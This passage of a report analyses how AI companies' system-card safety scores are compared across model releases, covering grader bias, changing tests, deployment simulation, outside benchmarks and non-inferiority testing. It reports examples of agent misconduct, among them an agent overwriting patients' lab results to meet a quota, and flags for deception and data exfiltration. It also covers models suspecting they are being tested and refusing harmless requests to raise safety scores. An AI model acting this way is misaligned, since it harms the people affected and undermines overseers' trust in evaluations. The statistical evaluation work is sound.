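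The conclusion would be stronger if "losses" meant only the prompts on which the new model did worse than the old one. Google doesn't define the word or say whether reviewers also read the old model's answers. It does seem to review flagged content routinely, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (PDF) also describes the review, even though all five measures in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* improved.

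### What happens when staff check only one model

Reading the failed responses can expose a faulty test, as it apparently did for GPT-5.5's hate score, or reveal harm that the average score doesn't show. But if staff correct only the new model's results, the comparison with the older model becomes less fair.

In an invented example with 200 prompts, the old model gives ten unsafe answers and the new one gives 16, a true decline in safety of three percentage points. The grader flags all of these unsafe answers and also wrongly flags ten safe answers from each model.

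| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 10 | 16 |
| Safe answers flagged by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Original score | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| Score after correcting only the new model | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| Score after correcting both models | 0.950 | 0.920 |

The original scores show the decline correctly, because the grader's errors are equal for both models. When staff correct those errors only for the new model, it wrongly appears to have improved by two points, even though each correction is accurate.

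The same bias can arise across categories. Suppose four categories show changes of −3, −2, +2 and +3 points, all caused by grader error. If a company sees no reason to question the gains and corrects only the declines to zero, the average change rises from zero to +1.25 points. In the GPT-5.5 table, OpenAI reported a check that excused the fall in hate but did not comment on the rise in harassment from 0.790 to 0.822, though it may have checked both.

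Reading only the answers that the grader flagged as unsafe also biases scores upward, because reviewers can correct false positives but can't find unsafe answers that the grader missed.

The remedy is to relabel both models' answers to the discordant prompts without revealing which model wrote them. At least two reviewers would label each answer using the written policy, with the answers presented in random order. The company would then repeat the McNemar test with the corrected labels. If GPT-5.5's hate test had 317 prompts, at most 60 would have been discordant, so reviewers would have needed to read at most 120 answers (own calculation).

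Reviewers should also check a random sample of the prompts where the grader gave both models' answers the same label. If one answer was safe and the other unsafe, the original labels would not show a real difference between the models. Hiding which model wrote each answer should make reviewers less likely to judge the new model more kindly, though experienced reviewers may still recognize a model's style.

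Companies have a reasonable case for reviewing by severity instead. Expert time is limited, and one set of workable instructions for an attack matters more than many mildly offensive jokes. Google DeepMind says its review is meant to find egregious or dangerous material. Staff can do that by reading only the new model's flagged answers, because dangerous material is a problem even if the old model produced it too.

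But that kind of review can't show that the new model is no worse than its predecessor. To compare severity fairly, reviewers would have to rate both models' failures on the same scale, again without knowing which model produced each one. They should also report how many failures were mild, since a large increase in mild failures may still matter to users.

### New tests and old scores

Prompts, policies, graders and the older models themselves can change from card to card. The table shows how much this can affect scores by comparing GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores in its own November 2025 card with those in the GPT-5.5 card. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

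| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking, own card | GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.5 card | GPT-5.5 | Apparent change across cards, in points | Change within the GPT-5.5 card, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.846 | −8.4 | +4.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.895 | 0.933 | 0.925 | +3.0 | −0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.860 | 0.990 | 0.993 | +13.3 | +0.3 |
| Hate | 0.839 | 0.808 | 0.868 | +2.9 | +6.0 |

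In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.5 scores better than GPT-5.1 Thinking on violence and worse on sexual content. Comparing the models' scores across the two cards reverses both results. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of each difference comes from the test and how much from updates to the model.

Changing the definition of a failure can have an even larger effect. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with jailbreak prompts. The first version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The second counted only those that the grader also labeled harmful, which cut the overall rates by a half to two-thirds. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least in both versions. But comparing one model's rate from the first version with another's from the second could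 show a large improvement that never happened. The harmful label is also uncertain, since a second, larger grader confirmed it for only 34 of 46 answers.

Merging categories, as OpenAI did with hate and harassment, can also hide a decline. In the GPT-5.5 card, where the two were still separate, hate fell by 7.5 points while harassment rose by 3.2. If each had made up half of the prompts in a merged category, the score would have fallen by about two points. If harassment had made up three-quarters, the score would have risen by half a point (own calculation). The merged score can't be compared with earlier hate scores, because the two can differ even if the models behave the same.

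Renaming "violence" as "gore" should be harmless, because OpenAI says the underlying test stayed the same. Readers can compare the two rows if nothing else in the test has changed, though they may not realise that the rows are connected. Removing a test ends its series of scores. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI dropped its image tests for illicit behaviour and attack planning, saying that other evaluations of disallowed content already measured those harms. Later image tables therefore can't show a decline in either area.

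Google's model cards report only changes from the previous model. Text safety got 1.17 points worse with Gemini 3.7 Flash, then 0.4 points better with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind warns that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because it has refined its automated tests and updated its prompts. Adding the two changes to get a 0.77-point decline from Gemini 3.6 Flash would be meaningful only if both versions of the test measured the same thing.

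Mistakes in running a test can also change a published score. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores on 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing the model, because it had configured the original tests incorrectly.

Companies can connect scores from the old and new versions of a test by running the same unchanged model on both. The difference between the two scores shows how much the new version changes that model's result, though the effect on other models may differ. OpenAI did part of this on the same day, when it updated some of its tests of whether models stay within their instructions and limits. It kept Astra's original results in the card and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. To connect scores in the safety categories, OpenAI would need to use a saved copy of the older model that no longer receives updates, and state in the cards which version of the prompts,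 policy and grader produced each score.

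## Can live traffic or outside tests settle whether a decline is real?

A lower score on hard prompts might not recur on other prompts, and users might never encounter the failures behind it. For further evidence, OpenAI replays past user conversations through the new model before a release, and runs online experiments in which it gives the model to some users and checks the answers. Researchers outside the company also test successive models. These methods detect large changes well, but many of the disputed declines are small or concern rare behaviour.

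### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or single answers, would be flagged for harassment, using a method it calls resampling or deployment simulation. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed details that could identify the users, and had GPT-5.5 replace the last answer with its own. OpenAI then extrapolated the share of new answers labelled unsafe to all traffic.

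OpenAI argues in its summary that the method avoids the skewed choice of prompts in ordinary tests because the conversations reflect recent use. Testers can also look for rarer failures by simulating more conversations, which takes computing power but no new hand-written prompts. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that conversations from real use lack most of the cues that let a model recognize a test.

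Unsafe answers are so rare in ordinary use that detecting an increase requires very large samples. The table shows how many turns per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe answer rate from 0.05%, at the usual 5% significance level (own calculation, assuming that turns are independent and that the two models fail on different turns).

| Unsafe answers with the new model | Size of the rise | Turns needed per model |
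|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | Sevenfold | 3,500 |
| 0.10% | Double | 47,000 |
| 0.07% | 40% | 235,000 |
| 0.055% | 10% | 3.3 million |

The 40% rise is the one OpenAI forecast for sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Adding turns reduces random error but not bias. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI lists several sources of bias. User traffic changes over time, as do the systems that process and label it, and a replay can't fully recreate the settings in which people used the model. OpenAI could see the combined effect by having GPT-5.4 Thinking answer its own old conversations again. The rates should have matched those of the original answers because the model was the same, but they differed.

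A fair comparison replays both models, because a bias matters less if it affects both equally. Suppose the replay overstates every rate by a fifth, and the true rate rises from 0.050% with the old model to 0.060% with the new one. Replaying both models would give 0.060% and 0.072%, still a 20% rise. Comparing the new model's replayed rate with the old model's live rate would instead give a 44% rise (own calculation).

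The method can also miss behavior that develops over a conversation, because the new model writes only the last answer. If the new model tended to encourage a lonely user to depend on it gradually over 30 answers, the replay would test only the 30th, and the previous model would have written the other 29.

OpenAI makes fairly modest claims about the accuracy of its forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 card, it says that in earlier research it could predict whether true rates "would have very significant increases". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method "generally outperforms traditional evaluations". It also explains that a forecast can be checked by applying the same measurement to real traffic after release. A method that passes this check for large increases may still be unable to confirm a small one.

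OpenAI tried the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations, and reported the results on its alignment research blog. The forecasts were roughly proportional to the rates in current use, with a best-fit slope of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Public conversations can therefore help distinguish common failures from rare ones. But a correlation of 0.65 leaves 58% of the variation unexplained (own calculation). Errors of that size would probably hide a 40% rise in one category, unless the errors were nearly the same for both models.

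### The conflict over emotional reliance

The GPT-5.5 Instant card reports different results from an offline test and an experiment with live users. In the offline test, which used simulated conversations about emotional reliance, the share of safe messages fell from 0.995 to 0.963, a decline OpenAI called not statistically significant. In online experiments, OpenAI did not observe an increase in undesirable responses on emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to "investigate the disparities" between the two kinds of test.

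That promise to investigate is hard to reconcile with the finding that the offline decline was not significant. If the decline were only chance, there would be little to investigate, so OpenAI evidently thought it might be real.

Both results could be correct. The simulated users try to steer the model toward bad answers, which most real users don't do. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from a conversation like the simulated ones, and 0.05% of all other messages are unsafe. If the failure rate in those conversations rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, there would be 32 more unsafe messages per million. The overall rate would rise only from 0.050% to 0.054%, and an experiment would need about 8 million messages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase (own calculation). In a smaller experiment, OpenAI would probably observe no increase even though the decline was real.

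OpenAI doesn't say how many users took part or how large an increase the experiment could have detected. Its statement that it "did not observe an increase" therefore has the same weakness as "not statistically significant".

Other explanations are possible. Emotional reliance may take weeks to develop, so a short experiment could end before it appears. Safeguards outside the model may have stopped some bad answers in the live product. The offline decline may also have come from a few simulated conversations that went badly throughout.

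OpenAI could test the last explanation by running the simulation again with new conversations. If 2% of conversations with the old model and 10% with the new one contained an unsafe message, about 150 conversations per model would usually be enough to detect the difference (own calculation, using invented rates). That is far fewer than the millions of live messages in the earlier example, because the simulation concentrates on situations where the model is likely to fail.

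The August update had the same kind of mismatch for self-harm, but the offline decline was statistically significant, so chance is a less convincing explanation. More likely, the live experiments missed a real change, or conversations like the simulated ones are too rare to affect the overall rate.

### Fifty thousand coding tasks, 108 serious flags

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent changes files and contacts other systems. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI built a simulator that makes up the replies of outside tools, with access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time. To check its realism, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the real one 52.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

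OpenAI later used this kind of simulation to compare GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol on 50,319 matched tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and reported the results in a GPT-6 Sol appendix added to the Astra card. An automated monitor rated misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 flags fell from 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42 for GPT-6 Sol (0.131% to 0.083% of tasks), and neither model received a level 4 flag. The share of tasks with a level 1 or 2 flag fell from 19.67% to 14.80%.

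Chance can't plausibly explain the fall in minor flags, from about 9,900 tasks to 7,450. But the two models received only 108 flags in total for serious misconduct. If each model's flags are all on different tasks, the McNemar test gives a p-value of at most about 0.03, however many tasks both models failed. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 6% to 57% (own calculation, treating the two counts as independent). GPT-6 Sol therefore probably does receive fewer serious flags, but OpenAI's estimate of a 36% reduction is very imprecise. Even if that estimate were exactly right, a second simulation of the same size would give a significant result only about two times in three.

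A modest decline would be much harder to detect. If a new model received 20% more serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would need about 330,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At the 0.01% rate that OpenAI reported for level 3 misconduct in the GPT-5.5 card, 50,000 tasks would produce about five serious flags per model (own calculation).

The evidence is even weaker for each kind of misconduct. Among the minor flags, the largest falls were in ignoring instructions, concealing uncertainty, and deception. Flags for exfiltration (moving data out without permission) increased, which OpenAI mentions in half a sentence after the overall improvement. Readers would especially want to know whether serious exfiltration increased too, but the test could easily miss such an increase. If serious exfiltration flags had doubled from four to eight, all on different tasks, the p-value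 would be 0.39 (own calculation).

The models also sometimes suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 4.76% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original traffic. OpenAI's summary of deployment simulation says that models don't seem able to tell simulated conversations from real ones, but simulated coding work is apparently harder to disguise. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would favour GPT-6 Sol in this comparison.

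OpenAI checked for this by leaving out every task on which GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra had expressed such a suspicion. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's coding work differs from its customers', so the result is mainly evidence about risks inside the company.

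### Outside tests of successive models

Outside researchers can test an old and a new model on the same tasks. They can also publish the sample sizes and intervals that the companies' safety tables leave out.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents break rules to meet a target in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Their test, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios, each with one version that demands the result and another that only describes why it matters. One scenario asks an agent to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 met the quota by overwriting the laboratory results of the other 25 patients. Four language models scored each run, and the researchers counted it as misconduct if the median score was at least 3 out of 5.

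They compared nine models with earlier ones from the same families. To calculate the intervals, they repeatedly drew 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and measured the difference between the two models each time.

| Old → new model | Misconduct rate | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
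| Qwen 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2-0905 → K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

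Four of the nine newer models did worse, but only the declines for Grok and GPT are larger than sampling error can readily explain. If no model had changed, two or more false declines in nine independent comparisons would occur only about one time in 50 (own calculation). For the smaller Qwen model, the data are consistent with anything from a 12-point improvement to a 21-point decline. Even Gemini's improvement of nearly 12 points isn't significant. Forty scenarios can establish a large change, but they give little evidence about changes of a few points, which are common in system cards.

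Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came between them, so the increase from about five bad runs to 17 may have built up over several releases. GPT's average severity score also rose, but the interval for that change includes zero. The researchers caution that their scenarios are synthetic, that no person checked the judges' scores, and that the results don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

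Mitra's study of Google's Gemma models could not have produced a significant result. It ran an automated search for successful jailbreak prompts three times per model, each time from a different random starting point (seed). The average success rate rose from 19.0% for Gemma 2 to 33.7% for Gemma 3, and every Gemma 3 run was worse than every Gemma 2 run.

A permutation test measures how often randomly shuffling the model labels would separate the runs this cleanly. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the runs this cleanly, one in each direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The first version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra withdrew after finding an error in the code. With four seeds per model the minimum would have been 0.029, and with five it would have been 0.008 (own calculation).

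A simpler test in the same study may provide stronger evidence. Mitra also gave each model 400 fixed prompts without the automated search, and the success rate rose from 5.2% for Gemma 2 to 11.3% for Gemma 3. These rates correspond to about 21 and 45 prompts, which gives a McNemar p-value below 0.01 however much the failures overlap (own calculation). But the test had only one run per model, and a second grader often contradicted the one that supplied the labels.

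Attack success rates fell in both categories in the next generation, but by different amounts. The rate for cybercrime fell from 83.3% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4. The rate for misinformation fell from 79.6% to 52.8%, still far above Gemma 2's 16.7%. Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall but may have been much worse than Gemma 2 on misinformation. Its three runs varied widely in that category, with a standard deviation of 30.9 points.

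Larger tests with finer scoring can detect much smaller changes. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, asking each question five times. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each question, with points for correct information and for avoiding harmful advice. All changes between versions of a model were statistically significant (p < 0.001), though most were between −3% and +2%. The exception was Qwen, which improved by 16%.

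*HelpBench* can detect such small changes partly because it gives partial credit and averages the scores of five answers to each question. But it measures the quality of advice to honest users, so its results are not direct evidence about a decline in the hate or sexual content categories.

Its results also show why readers need more than a p-value. Grok 4.20 scored only 3% below Grok 4 overall, but it included 79% of the correct information the experts wanted, compared with 89% for Grok 4. Its rate of misconceptions and other content it should have avoided was 13%, up from 9%. Better delivery partly offset these declines in the overall score. Meiklejohn and colleagues also found that 14% of all answers scored below 65%, including some that could have put victims of abuse in danger.

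*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks that contained a safety risk. Each task was paired with a harmless version, so that a model couldn't appear safe merely because it was unable to do the work. Each model attempted both versions four times. Programs rather than a language model judged safety, by checking for actual harm such as a secret reaching an outside server. A task counted as unsafe if any of the four runs caused harm.

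GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 with all four harnesses the researchers used for both models. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With Codex, the share of unsafe tasks fell from 70.4% to 63.6%, a net improvement of 14 tasks. That result alone would be statistically significant only if the two models' outcomes differed on about 40 tasks or fewer (own calculation). The consistent results across the four harnesses add some support, though the tasks were the same each time. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 is much clearer, because the share of unsafe tasks fell by more than half with every harness tested.

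The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks with a simple harness and on 77.0% with Codex. Feng and colleagues suggest that instructions to keep working until the task is complete can make a model continue when it would otherwise stop. A company could therefore report a large decline, or hide one, by changing the harness between two releases.

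### What outsiders can't repeat

None of the four studies can confirm or refute a particular decline in OpenAI's tables. The GPT-5.5 result on ODCV-Bench is good evidence that one kind of misconduct increased, but it doesn't help explain why the extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.925. To check that fall, researchers would need OpenAI's prompts, its detailed policy, the grader and the exact versions of both models. They would also need access to the models without outside safeguards.

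Researchers can download models such as Gemma, keep an old version unchanged, and rerun it years later. With ChatGPT models, they depend on OpenAI to keep the old version available, and an update could change it between tests.

Outsiders also can't measure the rates in current use or run an experiment on ChatGPT's users, because the traffic is private. They can replay WildChat conversations through two models and compare the results, which would be a useful check on large changes. For emotional reliance, an outside group could write its own simulated users and test GPT-5.3 Instant against GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's result would look less like chance if the group found a decline too. But if it found none, the difference might come from how the two groups wrote their simulated users, and only OpenAI could run its original simulation again.

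## How could a company show that a new model is no worse?

A company could state the largest decline it would accept in a category and then show that the true decline is smaller. Drug companies do this when they compare a new drug with an established one. The method is called a non-inferiority test, and the largest acceptable decline is the non-inferiority margin.

### Reversing the burden of proof

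OpenAI's McNemar test assumes that the two models are equally safe unless there is enough evidence of a difference. A company that collects little evidence therefore keeps the favourable conclusion.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new model is unacceptably worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the method for drug trials in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). For a safety category, the two hypotheses would be:

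- null hypothesis: *D* ≥ *m*
- alternative: *D* < *m*

The company sets the margin, *m*, before the test. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for *D*, the true decline in the safe-response rate. The new model passes if the whole interval lies below *m*. A small test gives a wide interval, which makes it harder for the model to pass.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare the non-inferiority rule with one that releases a model whenever the test detects no harm. In one example, the new model is 20 points worse, the margin is five points, and the standard error is ten points. The "no detected harm" rule releases the model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

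The paper also reports simulations of models with 32 categories and 512 test examples in each. One category had a true decline of 2.2 points, slightly beyond its 2-point margin. The model passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. The 99.7% figure sounds worse than it is, because the decline exceeded the margin by only 0.2 points. But the "no detected harm" rule became more lenient as categories were added, because it used a Bonferroni correction. With a single category, the model passed that rule in 92.7% of trials.

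An equivalence test is stricter because the difference must lie between −*m* and +*m*, so even a much safer model would fail it. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely justifies calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar". Readers of a system card mainly need to know that safety hasn't fallen too far, which a non-inferiority test can show. Equivalence matters more when a change in either direction would be a problem, such as when a company replaces a grader and wants the scores to stay the same.

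### Four possible outcomes

The table shows possible outcomes with a margin of three points, using results from earlier sections. Positive numbers are declines. The two intervals for the Llama model are this report's calculations from the standard errors that Kübler and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Example | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Significant and beyond the margin | Misconduct by GPT-5.5 compared with GPT-5.1 (Li and colleagues) | 4.9 to 26.2 |
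| Significant but within the margin | A Llama model with less precise arithmetic (Kübler and colleagues) | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Not significant and within the margin | The same Llama model run twice, unchanged (Kübler and colleagues) | −0.2 to 0.1 |
| Inconclusive | Extremism score of GPT-5.5 Instant, assuming 53 prompts | −2 to 15 |

OpenAI's definition of "comparable" covers both of the last two rows, but the repeated Llama run is good evidence that nothing important changed, while the extremism result is compatible with a serious decline. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, avoids this confusion by separately labeling results that don't establish non-inferiority or equivalence as "no difference detected".

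An interval from one to six points would also be inconclusive about a three-point margin, although it would show that some decline had occurred.

A decline can be real and still small enough to accept, as in the second row. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the study's margin of ten. That margin would be far too loose for most safety categories. Five of the six declines in the main text table for GPT-5.5 Instant were smaller than ten points.

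If a company hasn't set a margin, it can still report the largest decline that the data don't rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and doesn't treat them as proof of equivalence, because they are calculated from the data rather than set in advance. For extremism, the bound would be about 15 points.

### How many prompts would the test need?

Suppose a company wants to detect a fall in the safe-response rate from 0.95 to 0.92, with 80% power at the 5% level. If it gives each model different prompts, the number needed per model is

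*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The result is about 1,055 prompts per model, or 2,110 in total.

The company needs fewer prompts if it tests both models on the same ones. Suppose 6% of prompts fail only on the new model and 3% fail only on the old one. *V* in Miller's formula is then 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0891, and the company needs about 780 prompts (own calculation).

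Both figures are for detecting a difference. For non-inferiority, the company has to distinguish the true decline from the margin instead of from zero, so the formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / (*m* − *D*)²

The table applies it to paired prompts, assuming that 9% are discordant (own calculation).

| True change in the new model | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
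|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point safer | 200 | 440 | 780 |
| No change | 280 | 780 | 1,800 |
| 1 point less safe | 440 | 1,800 | 7,000 |
| 2 points less safe | 780 | 7,000 | No number is enough |

If the two models are equally safe, ruling out a three-point decline takes about as many prompts as detecting one. But the number rises steeply as the true decline approaches three points. If the new model is two points worse, reliably showing that the decline is smaller than three points would take 7,000 prompts.

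Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies similar calculations to models compressed to reduce running costs. The scores of two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 maths questions, but 17.7% of the individual results differed. Singh calculates that showing that two versions score within two points of each other would take 2,730 questions.

Even 2,730 questions are probably too few. Singh's formula gives 80% power for a single one-sided test, but an equivalence test requires passing two, one in each direction. If the models were equal, 2,730 questions would give only about 60% power, and 80% would take about 3,780 (own calculation). Singh also uses a 90% interval, as is usual for equivalence tests, while the FDA's 95% interval would require still more questions.

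Very small prompt sets can't show that any decline is within a strict margin. Even if two models gave identical results on 53 prompts, a decline of up to 6.7 points would remain plausible. Ruling out a three-point decline takes at least 122 prompts, and a one-point decline at least 368 (own calculation).

### Finding enough hard prompts

Realistic, difficult prompts are scarce, and a company can't write thousands of them for every category before each release. It can translate or reword existing prompts, but each new version adds less information than an entirely new prompt would. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, therefore groups all versions of an original prompt when it calculates confidence intervals.

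A common approximation for the effective number of prompts is *n*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the total number of prompts, *k* is the number of versions of each original, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions of each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones (own calculation).

Companies can also drop prompts that are unlikely to show a difference between the models, as Kübler and colleagues did with almost half of one large test. For safety prompts, this could remove the cases where only the new model fails.

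The margin also has to change with the prompt set. If a company removes the half of the prompts on which the models always agree, a three-point decline becomes a six-point decline, so keeping a three-point margin would make the test much stricter.

If there are still too few prompts, the company can report an inconclusive result.

### Could a bad model have failed?

Poor measurement usually makes a difference harder to find, which helps a new model pass a non-inferiority test. The FDA therefore requires evidence that a clinical trial has "assay sensitivity", meaning that it could have detected a difference if there had been one.

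A saturated prompt set would not meet this requirement, and a test whose grader makes enough errors to hide real declines might not either. A company could check its test by running a deliberately weakened model on the same prompts. If the weakened model also passed, the new model's pass would be little evidence that it is no worse.

Testing many versions of a model also makes it more likely that an unacceptable one passes by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. When a company could release any candidate that passed an uncorrected test, it released one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the test's significance cutoff by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent, whereas successive versions of a real model would be more alike, so testing many of them would probably raise the error rate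 less. A company can avoid the problem by choosing one version first and testing it on new prompts.

### Choosing the margin

The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Trials against a placebo had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. Reteplase had to preserve at least half of the lower figure, 2.1, so the margin was a 1.05-point increase in mortality over streptokinase. A trial ruled out an increase that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

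This rule would be too lenient for most safety categories. The closest equivalent to a placebo is a model without safety training. If such a model failed on 60% of the prompts and the baseline failed on 5%, preserving half of the benefit would allow failures to rise by 27.5 points (own calculation, using invented rates). The FDA's guidance also covers the effectiveness of drugs, not their safety. AI companies can use its method, but their margins have to reflect how much more harm is acceptable.

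Severe categories should therefore have tighter margins. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) lists margins from three medical trials: 3.5 points for recurrent blood clots or death, 8 points for treating pneumonia in children, and 12 points for controlling HIV. An AI company might similarly set a margin of one point for sexual content involving minors and five points for gore.

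Ruling out a decline of one percentage point or more would take about 7,000 prompts if the two models were equally safe and their results differed on 9% of prompts. Counting only serious failures could reduce that number, because the results would differ on fewer prompts. If they differed on 2%, about 1,600 prompts would be enough (own calculation).

A three-point margin would also let a failure rate quadruple from 1% to 4%, so companies could limit the ratio of the new rate to the old one as well as the change in points.

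Someone still has to decide how large a decline is acceptable, and the company has a commercial interest in a loose margin. Drug trials also depend on this kind of judgement. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the FDA had defined its clinical margin "vaguely" and "subjectively". The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, says that no rule can cover every clinical situation. For AI models, outside specialists could propose the margins. For example, child-protection experts could propose the margin for sexual content involving minors, and suicide-prevention experts could propose the one for self-harm.

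Researchers sometimes choose margins for convenience. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) rejected a stricter margin because it would have required "impractically large samples". That is a sensible reason to limit a study, but it doesn't make a larger decline less harmful. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses a rule that can widen the margin when measurements are noisy. If a safety test used such a rule, a company could get a wider margin by testing fewer prompts.

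*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) handles this better by explaining its five-point margin and also reporting results at three and seven points. A company could publish its margin before testing and the full confidence interval afterwards, so that readers can apply a stricter standard if they want one.

Small declines can add up over several releases, even if each one is within a strict margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed earlier model or setting a limit on the total decline.

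### When every category has to pass

Zhang and colleagues explain that a company doesn't need a Bonferroni correction when it requires every category to pass. If a model is unacceptably worse in at least one category, it can be released only if that category passes by mistake. Adding more categories doesn't make such a mistake more likely.

Requiring a pass in every category makes it harder for a good model to pass. With 80% power in each of nine independent categories, a model that is no worse in any of them would pass all nine only 13% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all nine to 80% would take about 1,540 prompts per category, or nearly 14,000 in total, assuming a margin of three percentage points and different results from the old and new models on 9% of prompts (own calculation).

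Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In their second experiment, the candidates averaged about 95.5% accuracy and the old networks 94.8%, but every candidate failed the test and none replaced an old network. With only 35 to 37 examples per digit, their very cautious formula would have required a gain of roughly 38 points on every digit (own calculation, assuming a 5% error level), so no realistic candidate could have passed. A less conservative test would help, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that companies could certify language models at a realistic cost.

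Strict margins could also block a model that is safer overall. For example, a three-point margin for harassment would probably have blocked GPT-5.1 Thinking, and users would have missed its large improvement on mental health.

This is a good argument against using the same narrow margin for every category. The FDA allows a larger margin when a new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. An AI company could likewise decide in advance to allow a wider margin for harassment if the new model improves greatly on mental health, while keeping a strict limit for the most dangerous categories.

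### Safer answers or more refusals?

A model can raise its safety scores by refusing more requests, so companies also need a margin for refusals of harmless requests. The new model should have to pass both tests.

*ReSI* (2026), a method for repeated safety training, sets such a limit. It accepts a new version only if the version does better on 128 harmful requests and its compliance with harmless requests falls by no more than three percentage points. But the harmless set has only 50 prompts, so each counts for two points. Even if both versions gave identical results, a true fall of about seven points would remain plausible (own calculation). ReSI compares only the observed fall with the limit, so it doesn't establish non-inferiority.

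The company also has to decide what counts as a refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that its safety training appeared to cause more unnecessary refusals, but most of the increase disappeared when it counted only full refusals and left out partial or hedged answers. A company that applied its margin only to full refusals could miss a real loss of usefulness.

### What official guidance asks for

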